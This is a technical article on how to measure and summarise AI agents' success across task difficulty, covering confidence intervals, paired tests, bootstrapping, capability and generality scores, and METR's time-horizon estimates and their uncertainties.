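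The simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, fails when $\hat{p}$ is at or near 0 or 1. It would give B an interval from 0% to 0% on the very hard tasks, even though ten failures don't prove that B could never solve one.

The intervals for the easy tasks don't overlap, but those for the very hard tasks do. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the agents differ on the very hard tasks, because both attempted the same tasks and a *paired* test can compare their results task by task. An exact paired test ignores the tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any remaining task.

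On the very hard tasks, A solved four that B failed, and B solved none that A failed. If the agents were equally good, one of them would win all four with probability $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. On the easy tasks, the result depends on whether A also failed the two that B failed. If it did, B has ten wins to none and $p = 0.002$. If A solved both, B has twelve wins to two and $p = 0.013$. B's lead on easy tasks is well supported in both cases, but A's lead on very hard tasks is not well supported.

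About 20 very hard tasks would probably be enough to detect a difference between A and B. With no losses, A needs at least six wins to get $p$ below 0.05, since five wins give $p = 0.063$. If A's true success rate is 40% and B's is zero, A has an 87% chance of at least six wins in 20 tasks, but only a 60% chance in 15. If B's true rate is 10% instead, the evaluator would need about 40 tasks for a similar chance of detecting the difference.

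Merging the top two levels would also help. A solves 14 of those 30 tasks and B solves 4, which gives a $p$ between 0.002 and 0.031, depending on how many tasks both solved. So the suite can support the claim that A is better on the hardest 30 tasks taken together, provided the evaluator planned the merge before seeing the results.

### Why six runs aren't six observations

When a level has only ten tasks, running each task more often can add little evidence about tasks of that difficulty in general. Suppose A runs each very hard task six times and always succeeds on the same four. It now has 24 successes in 60 runs, and treating these as 60 independent observations gives an interval of 29–53%. But A has still attempted only ten different tasks, so the interval should stay close to 17–69%.

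Real agents behave much like this. In METR's data, repeated runs on the same task usually have the same outcome, because tasks at the same difficulty level are not equally hard for a given agent. Among tasks near its time horizon, for example, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This spread within a level determines how much extra runs can help. If an evaluator runs $n$ tasks $m$ times each, and the agent's true success probability on task $i$ is $p_i$, the variance of the level's average is

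$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{m}\right)$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term, which is luck within a task. For a level like GPT-5's, with a 50% success rate on the mixed tasks, running each task six times instead of once lowers the standard error by 15%. Running six times as many tasks once each would lower it by 59%. Repeated runs are still worthwhile when new tasks are expensive, and they are the only way to find out which tasks give mixed results.

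Spread also matters to anyone using the agent. Suppose a user can recognise a correct answer and will try each task up to three times. If every task at a level had a 50% success rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's three-way split, that figure would be 62.5%, because trying again doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails. A profile should therefore show each task as a faint dot behind the level's average, or at least give the shares of tasks that the agent always, sometimes and never solves.

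### Weighting related tasks

Tasks can be related too. METR's tasks come from about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. If all four of A's very hard successes came from one family, they would mostly show that A can handle one kind of very hard task, and even $p = 0.125$ would overstate the evidence.

Large families also affect the average itself. Suppose a level has one family of 16 tasks, of which an agent solves 12, and four families of one task each, all of which it fails. Counting every task equally gives 60%. Counting every family equally gives 15%. METR compromises by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. The large family then counts four times as much as each one-task family, and the average is 37.5%.

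An average that weights tasks equally estimates success on a task drawn at random from the suite, while one that weights families equally estimates success on a task from a randomly chosen family. Equal family weights make more sense if the tasks in a family are near-duplicates. The choice matters little for METR's time horizons, which change by less than 10% when the weights are dropped.

Weights don't correct the interval, so METR uses a *hierarchical bootstrap*. A computer draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each task, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This accounts for both kinds of correlation, but it fails for a level with no successes. Redrawing B's ten failures always gives ten failures, so the interval has no width. For such a level, a Wilson interval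 is safer, based on the number of tasks, or on the number of families if the tasks within each family are closely related.

### Levels or a fitted curve

Instead of averaging within levels, the evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the results from all the tasks. The curve doesn't depend on where the boundaries between levels fall, and it uses results from the whole range to estimate each part. Using the whole range helps when the curve has the right shape, but a few odd results at one end can then move the curve at the other end.

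METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the model's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9. The method that fits METR's logistic curve penalises a failure ten times as much where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 50%. A few errors on trivial tasks therefore make the curve shallower, which raises its predictions for very long tasks. When METR removed those errors, the curve became steeper, and the estimated horizon at 80% success almost doubled.

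A logistic curve can also hide a sudden drop in success rate. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, give or take 15 points, and none of those that take two to four hours. The fitted curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved more than half of the one- to two-hour tasks. Such a drop may be due to chance or to the particular tasks at each length, but readers who see only the curve wouldn't know it was there.

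A *monotone* fit requires only that success never rise with difficulty. It can show a sudden drop or a flat stretch, but not a dip followed by a recovery. If an agent solves 90%, 40%, 70% and 20% of the tasks at four equally large levels of increasing difficulty, the best monotone fit gives 90%, 55%, 55% and 20%. An evaluator who saw only the fit would miss a sign that the tasks at the second level may be flawed.

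More flexible curves don't always predict better. METR compared about a dozen methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting an agent's results on it. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each one added more noise than information. But curves with a shared slope can never cross, so they can't show the difference between A and B. This makes the method unsuitable for finding out whether two agents have different profiles, even though it predicts well across the whole population.

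A bend is more credible if it appears for several agents. METR tried fitting a flexible monotone curve to each agent separately, but this did no better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian's shared curve predicted better than the logistic, and it flattens between 2 and 30 minutes, a bend the logistic misses. For some agents with horizons in or near that range, Nguyen and Fithian's horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

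The best plot is probably a curve drawn over the averages for each level, with intervals and task counts. If the intervals of several neighbouring points all lie entirely on the same side of the curve, the reader should trust the points over the curve. The curve also shouldn't be forced to start at 100%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rates tasks on several kinds of demand, fits decreasing curves to five levels and finds that some start much lower.

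### Reading the shape

Two profiles are *parallel* if one is a copy of the other shifted along the difficulty axis. The size of the shift measures one agent's lead better than the vertical gap does, because the gap shrinks where both agents nearly always succeed or fail. On a logistic curve, the same advantage that raises a 50% success rate to 73% raises a 95% rate only to 98%. An agent that seems to lead only at the middle levels may therefore have the same advantage at every level.

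*Crossing* profiles mean that each agent is better at some difficulties, so the evaluator needs good evidence on both sides of the crossing. For A and B, the evidence is strong on the easy side, but it is adequate on the hard side only if the top two levels are merged. Fitted slopes are weaker evidence than results at the levels themselves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's estimates, gives GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 almost equal 80% horizons of about 66 and 70 minutes, but 50% horizons of about 5.9 and 12 hours. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the two models are about equally reliable on hour-long tasks and that Claude is far ahead on day-long ones. But the intervals overlap at both success rates, and Claude's shallow slope comes partly from its occasional failures on trivial tasks.

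The first step in interpreting a flat profile is to compare it with other agents' profiles. If they are flat too, the difficulty measure probably doesn't predict failure. If only one agent's profile is flat, that agent may really be as unreliable on easy tasks as on hard ones. Wrong difficulty labels also flatten a profile. If an agent solves every easy task and no hard ones, but a fifth of the tasks at each level belong in the other, its profile will show success rates of 80% and 20% instead of 100% and 0%.

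A *steep* profile falls quickly from high to low. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* describes the extreme case, in which an agent passes every task up to some difficulty and fails every harder one. If that difficulty lies in the middle of a level, the agent will score about 50% there, even though its result on each task is certain. Splitting the level in two would show the drop, if the level has enough tasks.

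A profile is *cut off at the top* if the agent still often succeeds at the hardest level, as A does. The suite then has no tasks hard enough to show where the agent stops succeeding, so any estimate of that point is an extrapolation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, although no task in METR's suite was longer than about 30 hours. Results on existing tasks support the lower figure, but the upper one depends on the assumed curve.

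Harder tasks would fix that, but more runs on the same tasks wouldn't. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the longest tasks have the least reliable labels. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had measured human times.

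If those times are all wrong in the same direction, the whole profile moves sideways. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Independent errors had less effect, widening the intervals by 14%. A shared error mostly preserves the comparison between two agents because it moves both profiles together.

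### When an agent solves hard tasks but fails easier ones

Sometimes an agent's profile rises with difficulty, or the agent solves one task far above the level where it usually fails. This may reflect a real ability that the difficulty measure misses, but more ordinary explanations should be checked first.

A task's difficulty label may be wrong. The longest time estimates are more likely than others to be too high, just as the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be. If agents that do poorly on other tasks also solve a task labeled hard, it is probably easier than its label. The evaluator should also examine the easy tasks that agents failed, since one that strong agents keep failing may be broken.

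The agent may have seen the answer during training. One way to check is to compare its results on public and private tasks. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the suite's five public tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

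METR thinks these scores are probably legitimate, though they look like the result of a leak. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR attributes the pattern to the large effect that a few long tasks can have on the result. The same caution applies to A's four very hard successes.

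The best way to catch faulty grading is to read the runs, especially the few successes that determine the top of the profile. It is better to check a sample of failures too, because an evaluator who reads only the surprising successes will miss runs that were wrongly marked as failures.

Luck matters most in multiple-choice tests. With four options, an agent that guesses will get about 5 of 20 very hard questions right, so its profile will level off at about 25% instead of falling to zero. Shuffling the options between runs will expose this. Rerunning the questions unchanged may not, because an agent that always chooses "C" will get the same ones right every time. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that even a very simple agent can have a success at a high difficulty if it happens to solve one hard instance. Averaging over many instances of similar difficulty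 reduces the effect of such flukes.

If the success passes these checks, the evaluator should credit it. The task may depend on something the agent does unusually well, such as searching a large amount of text, and a single difficulty number doesn't describe that.

### Running only some of the tasks

Running every task several times is expensive. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on a set of well-known agent benchmarks at about $800, and the cost of a single run of the most expensive one at up to $2,829. He used results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses to test whether evaluators could run fewer tasks and still rank agents correctly.

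His method keeps only tasks with success rates between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. This range comes from item response theory, in which a task with success probability $p$ provides information about ability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full benchmarks' rankings, and 0.87 in the worst case. Random subsets of the same size did well on average, but the correlation could fall to 0.54 for an unlucky subset. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

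When Ndzomga also tried keeping only the hardest tasks, the correlation was just 0.64, because tasks that every agent fails can't distinguish between agents. Keeping only the easiest tasks worked almost as well as keeping the middle range, largely because several benchmarks have so few easy tasks that the two subsets were nearly the same.

Absolute scores were much harder to predict than rankings. For agents in a harness that the method hadn't seen, the best subset for each benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.92, but its predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings from the reduced suite, and running the full benchmark after a major jump in capability or to support a claim about absolute ability.

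The filter removes the easiest and hardest tasks, which a difficulty profile needs. Suppose each task in the example suite had a past success rate equal to the average of A's and B's rates at its difficulty level. The easy tasks would have a rate of 82.5% and the very hard ones 20%, so the filter would drop both levels and keep the 30 moderate and 20 hard tasks. A would solve 28 of those 50 and B would solve 22. The tie at 60% would become a 56% to 44% lead for A, and the results would no longer show that B is more reliable on easy tasks or that A can solve some very hard ones.

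This doesn't contradict Ndzomga's results, since he aimed to reproduce the ranking of many agents by overall average, and most of those agents aren't tied. But a subset that reproduces this ranking also reproduces the average's flaws, including its dependence on the mix of environments in the suite.

An evaluator who needs to run fewer tasks should take a random sample from every level and weight the levels by their original shares when calculating the overall average. Ten tasks from each level would cut the example suite from 100 tasks to 40 and keep the shape of both profiles, but the scores would be less precise. With ten easy tasks, A would solve about seven and B nine or ten, which is too small a difference to show that B is better.

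## Reducing a difficulty profile to one or two numbers

A's and B's profiles cross, so neither agent is better at every difficulty. But someone who has to rank twenty agents, or chart five years of progress, usually wants only one or two numbers for each agent. Several methods can reduce a profile to those numbers, and whether A or B ranks higher depends on the method.

### Choosing a weight for each level

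The ordinary average weights each level by its share of the tasks, which often depends on what kind of task was easiest to collect. An evaluator can choose the weights instead. In the example suite, the levels are numbered from 1 (easy) to 4 (very hard), and the evaluator multiplies an agent's success rate at each level by that level's weight and adds the results.

| Weights for levels 1 to 4 | A | B |
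|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Totals can be compared only within a row. A scores higher with equal weights, and by a wide margin when weights rise with difficulty. B scores higher when each level counts half as much as the level below it. If each level's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight of the level below, B scores higher only when that fraction is less than about two-thirds.

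The C-test, the early test with letter sequences, used this kind of weighting. Its score multiplies the share of correct answers at each difficulty $h$ by $h^e$ and adds the results. Exponents of 0 and 1 give the first and second rows of the table. A beats B for every exponent above about −0.82, so B can win only if the evaluator chooses to give easy tasks more weight.

Under this formula, adding easy sequences would make the estimate for the easy levels more precise without giving those levels more influence. In the human trials that Hernández-Orallo describes, people got very few sequences right from difficulty 8 upwards. These levels added little to anyone's score, so the designers didn't need to keep adding harder sequences.

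Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence whose weights run the other way. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives each one the weight

$$p(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a sum over infinitely many environments can have a finite total, but simple environments count most. The halving weights in the table imitate this weighting on a small scale.

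Hernández-Orallo objects that most evaluators would want to give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones. He also objects that $K(\mu)$ measures the complexity of the environment instead of its difficulty, so an enormous maze with an easy escape would get almost no weight.

He also objects that program lengths depend on the programming language, and switching languages can add a few bits to any program. A few bits barely change the length of a long program, but the shortest programs carry most of the total weight, and three extra bits cut an environment's weight to an eighth. One could therefore get almost any set of weights by choosing the language.

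The language even affects how strongly the measure favours simple environments. Suppose programs consist of four-bit words, with one of the sixteen possible words reserved to mark the end. Adding a word divides the weight of each environment by 16 but multiplies the number of environments by 15, so the total weight at each length falls by only a sixteenth per word. With a less efficient encoding that has one program of each length, the total would halve with every bit. Hernández-Orallo instead proposes deciding first how much each difficulty should count, and then which tasks to use at that difficulty. That order seems better for any benchmark designer, because the importance given to each difficulty then doesn't depend on how someone happened to write the tasks down.

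### Capability as an area

With equal weights, the total has a simple meaning. If each level is one unit wide, so that level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1 and level 4 covers 3 to 4, the total is the area under the agent's profile. In the profile literature, this area is the agent's *capability*:

$$C(\pi) = \int_0^\infty \Psi_h(\pi)\,dh$$

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 6 and none beyond has a capability of 6. To double that, it would have to solve everything up to difficulty 12. Capability is therefore in the same units as difficulty, which makes it easier to interpret than the percentage of tasks solved in an arbitrary set.

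Unlike an average, the area doesn't fall when a benchmark gains a harder level. If the example suite gained a fifth level that B always fails, B's average over levels would drop from 44% to 35%, but its capability would stay at 1.75.

The fifth level would give new information about A, which still solves 40% of the tasks at level 4. The suite ends before A's success rate reaches zero, so 2.2 is only a lower limit on its capability. If the success rate kept falling by 10 points per level, A's capability would be 2.8.

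The area also needs a correction for guessing. If guessing keeps an agent's success rate at 25% on the hardest questions, each harder level adds 0.25 to the area, which grows without limit as levels are added. If $c$ is the success rate from guessing, an evaluator can replace each success rate $\Psi_h$ with $(\Psi_h - c)/(1-c)$ before calculating the area. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* allows for guessing in its general statistical model but leaves it out for video games, where an agent that acts at random should score poorly.

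Capability still depends on a choice of weights, because each level is now weighted by its width instead of its number of tasks. B would have the larger area if level 1 were wider than 1.2 times the width of level 3 plus 1.6 times the width of level 4, which is the same condition that applies to the shares of tasks in an average. Replacing shares with widths is an improvement if the difficulty scale has an independent justification. On a scale based on the logarithm of human time, for instance, the range from 2 to 30 minutes is almost four doublings wide, although tasks in it are about equally hard for AI. An agent that masters this range gains a lot of area for little real progress.

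### Generality as the inverse of spread

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* argues that an agent should count as general if it solves nearly all tasks up to some difficulty, even if it fails on harder ones. For example, a pocket calculator fails on numbers with too many digits, but most people would still call it a general tool for multiplication. They wouldn't say that of a calculator that could only multiply even numbers.

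The paper starts from a measure that ignores difficulty, the variance of an agent's results over all tasks. For pass/fail results with an average of $\bar{R}$, the variance is $\bar{R}(1-\bar{R})$, so it adds no information beyond the average. A and B both average 60% on the original suite, so both have a variance of 0.24.

To bring difficulty in, suppose that on each attempt an agent has a *limit*, $X$, and succeeds if the task's difficulty is below it. The limit can vary from one attempt to the next. The success rate at difficulty $h$ is then the probability that the limit exceeds $h$, or $\Psi_h = P(X > h)$. For any non-negative quantity, the mean and the mean square follow from these probabilities:

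$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \int_0^\infty \Psi_h\,dh, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X^2] = 2\int_0^\infty h\,\Psi_h\,dh$$

So capability is the agent's average limit. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the limit, and generality is its inverse:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\Psi_h\,dh - \left(\int_0^\infty \Psi_h\,dh\right)^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

In the example, the share of attempts with a given limit is the drop in success rate from that level to the next. A's success rate falls from 70% at level 1 to 60% at level 2, so 10% of its attempts have a limit of 1. An attempt with a limit of 0 fails even on easy tasks.

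| Limit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 (the top of the suite) | 40% | 0% |
| Mean (capability) | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| Mean square | 7.8 | 3.75 |
| Spread | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Generality | 0.58 | 1.21 |

A's spread is $\sqrt{7.8 - 2.2^2} = 1.72$ and B's is $\sqrt{3.75 - 1.75^2} = 0.83$. Most of B's limits are 1 or 2, whereas 70% of A's are at either end of the range. A's figure is a lower bound, because some of its attempts might succeed well beyond level 4. If its success rate kept falling by 10 points per level, the spread would be 2.48.

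The two-parameter model in item response theory gives each task a difficulty and a slope but gives each agent only an ability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* adds generality as the agent's counterpart to slope. A task with a high slope separates weak agents from strong ones, and an agent with high generality has a profile that separates easy tasks from hard ones.

### Whether evaluators should aim for generality

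*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar et al.) argues that evaluation should measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs over many tasks, rather than abstract notions of intelligence. On that view, B has some claim to be the better agent, since a user can rely on it for easy tasks and knows roughly how hard a task must be before B stops being useful. A fails 30% of easy tasks, and its successes are much harder to predict from a task's difficulty.

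However, agents with equal generality can differ greatly in capability. One calculator might multiply numbers of up to three digits without error, and another might do the same for numbers of up to thirty digits. Both have a spread of zero, as does an agent that fails every task.

Under this formula, an agent's generality can rise when the agent gets worse and fall when it improves. If A failed every task at levels 3 and 4, its capability would fall from 2.2 to 1.3, but its spread would also fall, from 1.72 to 0.90, and its generality would nearly double. If B learned to solve 20% of very hard tasks and did no worse elsewhere, its generality would drop from 1.21 to 0.86.

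Part of this disagreement is about what "generality" means. An agent that gives up on hard tasks now does fewer things, so it hasn't become more general in the sense that Dhar and colleagues intend, which is closer to high capability combined with a small spread. That combination is a reasonable goal, but generality defined as the inverse of spread is a poor goal by itself, and an evaluator who reports it should always report capability too.

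Spread is most useful for judging how far to trust the capability number. Capability predicts fairly well which tasks an agent will pass when its spread is small, but not when its spread is large, like A's. Failures on moderately hard tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent like A can't do something much harder.

### Time horizons

The best-known summary of a difficulty profile comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. It introduced the 50% time horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian extend the definition to any success rate. If $p(t)$ is an agent's success rate on tasks that take people time $t$, its $q$-time horizon is

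$$\text{th}_q = p^{-1}(q)$$

The inverse gives a single answer only if the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the median limit, and capability is the mean limit. The median has a practical advantage for an agent like A, whose profile the suite cuts off, because it doesn't depend on how far A's best attempts would go beyond level 4, as long as A's success rate has fallen below 50% by then.

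There are no human times for A and B, but difficulty levels can be used to find the same kind of crossing. A's success rate is exactly 50% at level 3. B's is 60% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, so by straight-line interpolation it crosses 50% at level 2.25. B crosses 80% at level 1.43, while A never reaches 80%, because it solves only 70% of even the easiest tasks. A therefore ranks higher by the 50% crossing, but someone who needed 80% reliability would choose B.

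METR usually finds the crossings from the logistic curve that it fits to each agent's results. If $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is its slope, solving the curve for a success rate of $q$ gives

$$\text{th}_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{th}_{0.8} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

An agent's 80% horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% horizon if its slope is 1, and a sixteenth as long if its slope is 0.5. Because the slope determines this ratio, the two horizons carry the same information as the 50% horizon and the slope. The slope also measures generality, since a logistic profile with slope $\beta$ has a spread of about $1.81/\beta$ on a natural-log scale.

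In METR's December 2025 estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a shorter 80% horizon. The formula gives slopes of 0.58 for Claude and 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or spreads of about 4.5 and 3.1 doublings in task length. The two curves cross at a task length of about 46 minutes, where each model succeeds roughly 74% of the time. The intervals around the horizons are wide, so the crossing point could easily be off by an hour or more, or the curves may not cross at all.

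A logistic curve always crosses 80% somewhere, even if the agent never reached that rate. For A, a straight line through the log-odds of success at the four levels would cross 80% at about level −0.3, well below the easiest tasks in the suite. An 80% horizon may therefore depend more on the assumed curve than on the agent's results.

The curve also has only two parameters, so it can't become shallower at one end alone. METR points out that better results on tasks an agent solves only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon, because the new successes make the whole curve shallower. METR would prefer a flexible curve for this purpose, but it had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and reproducing the whole analysis took about 300,000 fits, mostly for the intervals.

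One of the scores that Nguyen and Fithian use to check horizons gives a good sense of how much of the profile a horizon captures. It counts the mistakes made by predicting success on every task below the horizon and failure on every task above it. Both kinds of mistake are weighted equally for a 50% horizon, but for an 80% horizon, a failure below it counts four times as much as a success above it.

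On the original suite, the best dividing line for B falls between levels 2 and 3. It misclassifies 18 of the 100 tasks, because B fails 14 of the easy and moderate tasks and solves 4 of the hard ones. The best line for A misclassifies 38, so a horizon hardly improves on predicting that A always succeeds, which misclassifies 40. A single number therefore describes B well but A poorly, as expected from their spreads.

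### What a horizon doesn't mean

A 50% horizon of eight hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also can't reach an eight-hour horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the work between them.

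An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than eight hours. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. And because agents with longer horizons tend to fail in more complicated ways, doubling the horizon doesn't halve the remaining human work.

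A time horizon is specific to one kind of task. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because the agents were poor at interpreting the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A reader who sees "four hours" without being told the kind of task could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude about what the agent can do.

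### Separate slopes or a shared one

An alternative is to fit the same slope to every agent, which prevents the curves from crossing. The formula for $\text{th}_q$ then multiplies each agent's 50% horizon by the same factor. If one agent's 50% horizon is twice another's, its horizon at any other success rate is also twice as long.

A shared-slope model fitted to the results of A and B on the original suite gives both agents the same curve, which crosses 50% at about level 2.45 and 80% at about level 1.1. It predicts that each agent solves 82% of easy tasks and 17% of very hard ones. In fact, A solves 70% of the easy tasks and 40% of the very hard ones, while B solves 95% and 0%.

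This happens because the fitting procedure sets each agent's position so that the predicted number of successes equals the actual number, and A and B both have 60. If all agents attempt the same tasks the same number of times, a shared-slope horizon therefore ranks them in the same order as their average success rate. If the tasks are weighted, the ranking follows the weighted average instead. The horizon expresses the average in hours, which are easier to understand than percentages, but it can't distinguish agents with the same average.

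Fitting a separate slope for each agent also takes into account the total difficulty of the tasks it solves. If the levels are used as difficulties, A's 60 successes add up to 110 and B's to 86, which is enough to give A the shallower curve.

Nguyen and Fithian nonetheless confirmed METR's finding that a shared slope usually predicts new results better than separate slopes do. The shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures. It is therefore a sensible choice for charting progress over many agents. For comparing two agents closely, the success rates at each difficulty level are safer than either kind of fit.

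Nguyen and Fithian's item response model gives each agent an ability, with no reference to hours. After rescaling, these abilities are almost identical to the shared-slope horizons, and match them more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model do. The two suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability on the suite while reporting it in hours. If so, the order of the agents and the broad trend would still be informative, but the number of hours would be less trustworthy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, does not use human time as a unit.

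A compromise is to report success rates at a few fixed task lengths, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian plot each agent's predicted success rate against its release date, with one line for each of seven lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines are far apart where human time separates easy tasks from hard ones. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together because human time hardly predicts difficulty in that range. The plot is harder to read than a single time horizon, but it keeps much more of the difficulty profile.

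### How precise the hours are

Ordinary analysis decisions can change a horizon a lot. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while for older models it mainly affected the 80% horizons.

METR then tried other reasonable curves. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The standard curve tends to be too shallow for strong agents, which pushes the two horizons apart, so nearly all the changes brought them closer together.

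Errors in the human times also make the curve shallower. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%.

After this correction, four different fitting methods put the model's 50% horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. That agreement is encouraging, but the estimate is still imprecise. Adding a realistic amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, so estimating the effect of removing error is uncertain too. Using only private tasks lowered the estimates to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

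By May 2026, the suite was nearly too easy for the agents. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours that month, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

### METR's November 2026 update

According to the title of a November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The update reports diagnostics for the time horizon and uses a separate statistical model, MCI, alongside it. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The new material includes much longer tasks and more open-ended work whose answers a program can't simply check.

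In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

OpenAI reported a similar gap the same week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, probably explains some of the gap. It works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and benchmark designers prefer these tasks for the same reason.

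Tasks that depend on judgment are also hard to express as a time horizon. A time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, and a success rate that falls through 50% as tasks get longer. If models fail to design a useful evaluation whether the job takes a person a day or a month, there is no 50% crossing to report. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is real progress, but converting it into hours requires further assumptions. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

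### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

Many readers of METR's chart care more about the *doubling time*, the time it takes the best agents' horizons to double, than about any one agent's horizon. In January 2026, METR described the long-run rate as one doubling every six to seven months. More recent growth has been faster.

In every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, from late November 2026, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error could change them by a factor of 2.3.

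If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, but the growth rate is unaffected. A horizon that seems to grow from 2 hours to 4 might really have grown from 1 hour to 2, but it has doubled either way.

An error in METR's estimates of task times can affect the doubling time only if it changes with task length. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the estimates are right for the shortest tasks, but the error grows steadily until the longest tasks take twice as long as estimated. The true range would then be 14.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 7% shorter than METR's estimate. If the same error built up entirely between 30 minutes and 8 hours, the four apparent doublings in that range would really be five, and the doubling time over that range would be 20% shorter.

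That makes the recent acceleration less certain than the long-run trend. Most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a consistent error in estimating them could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. The available data don't show whether this happened.

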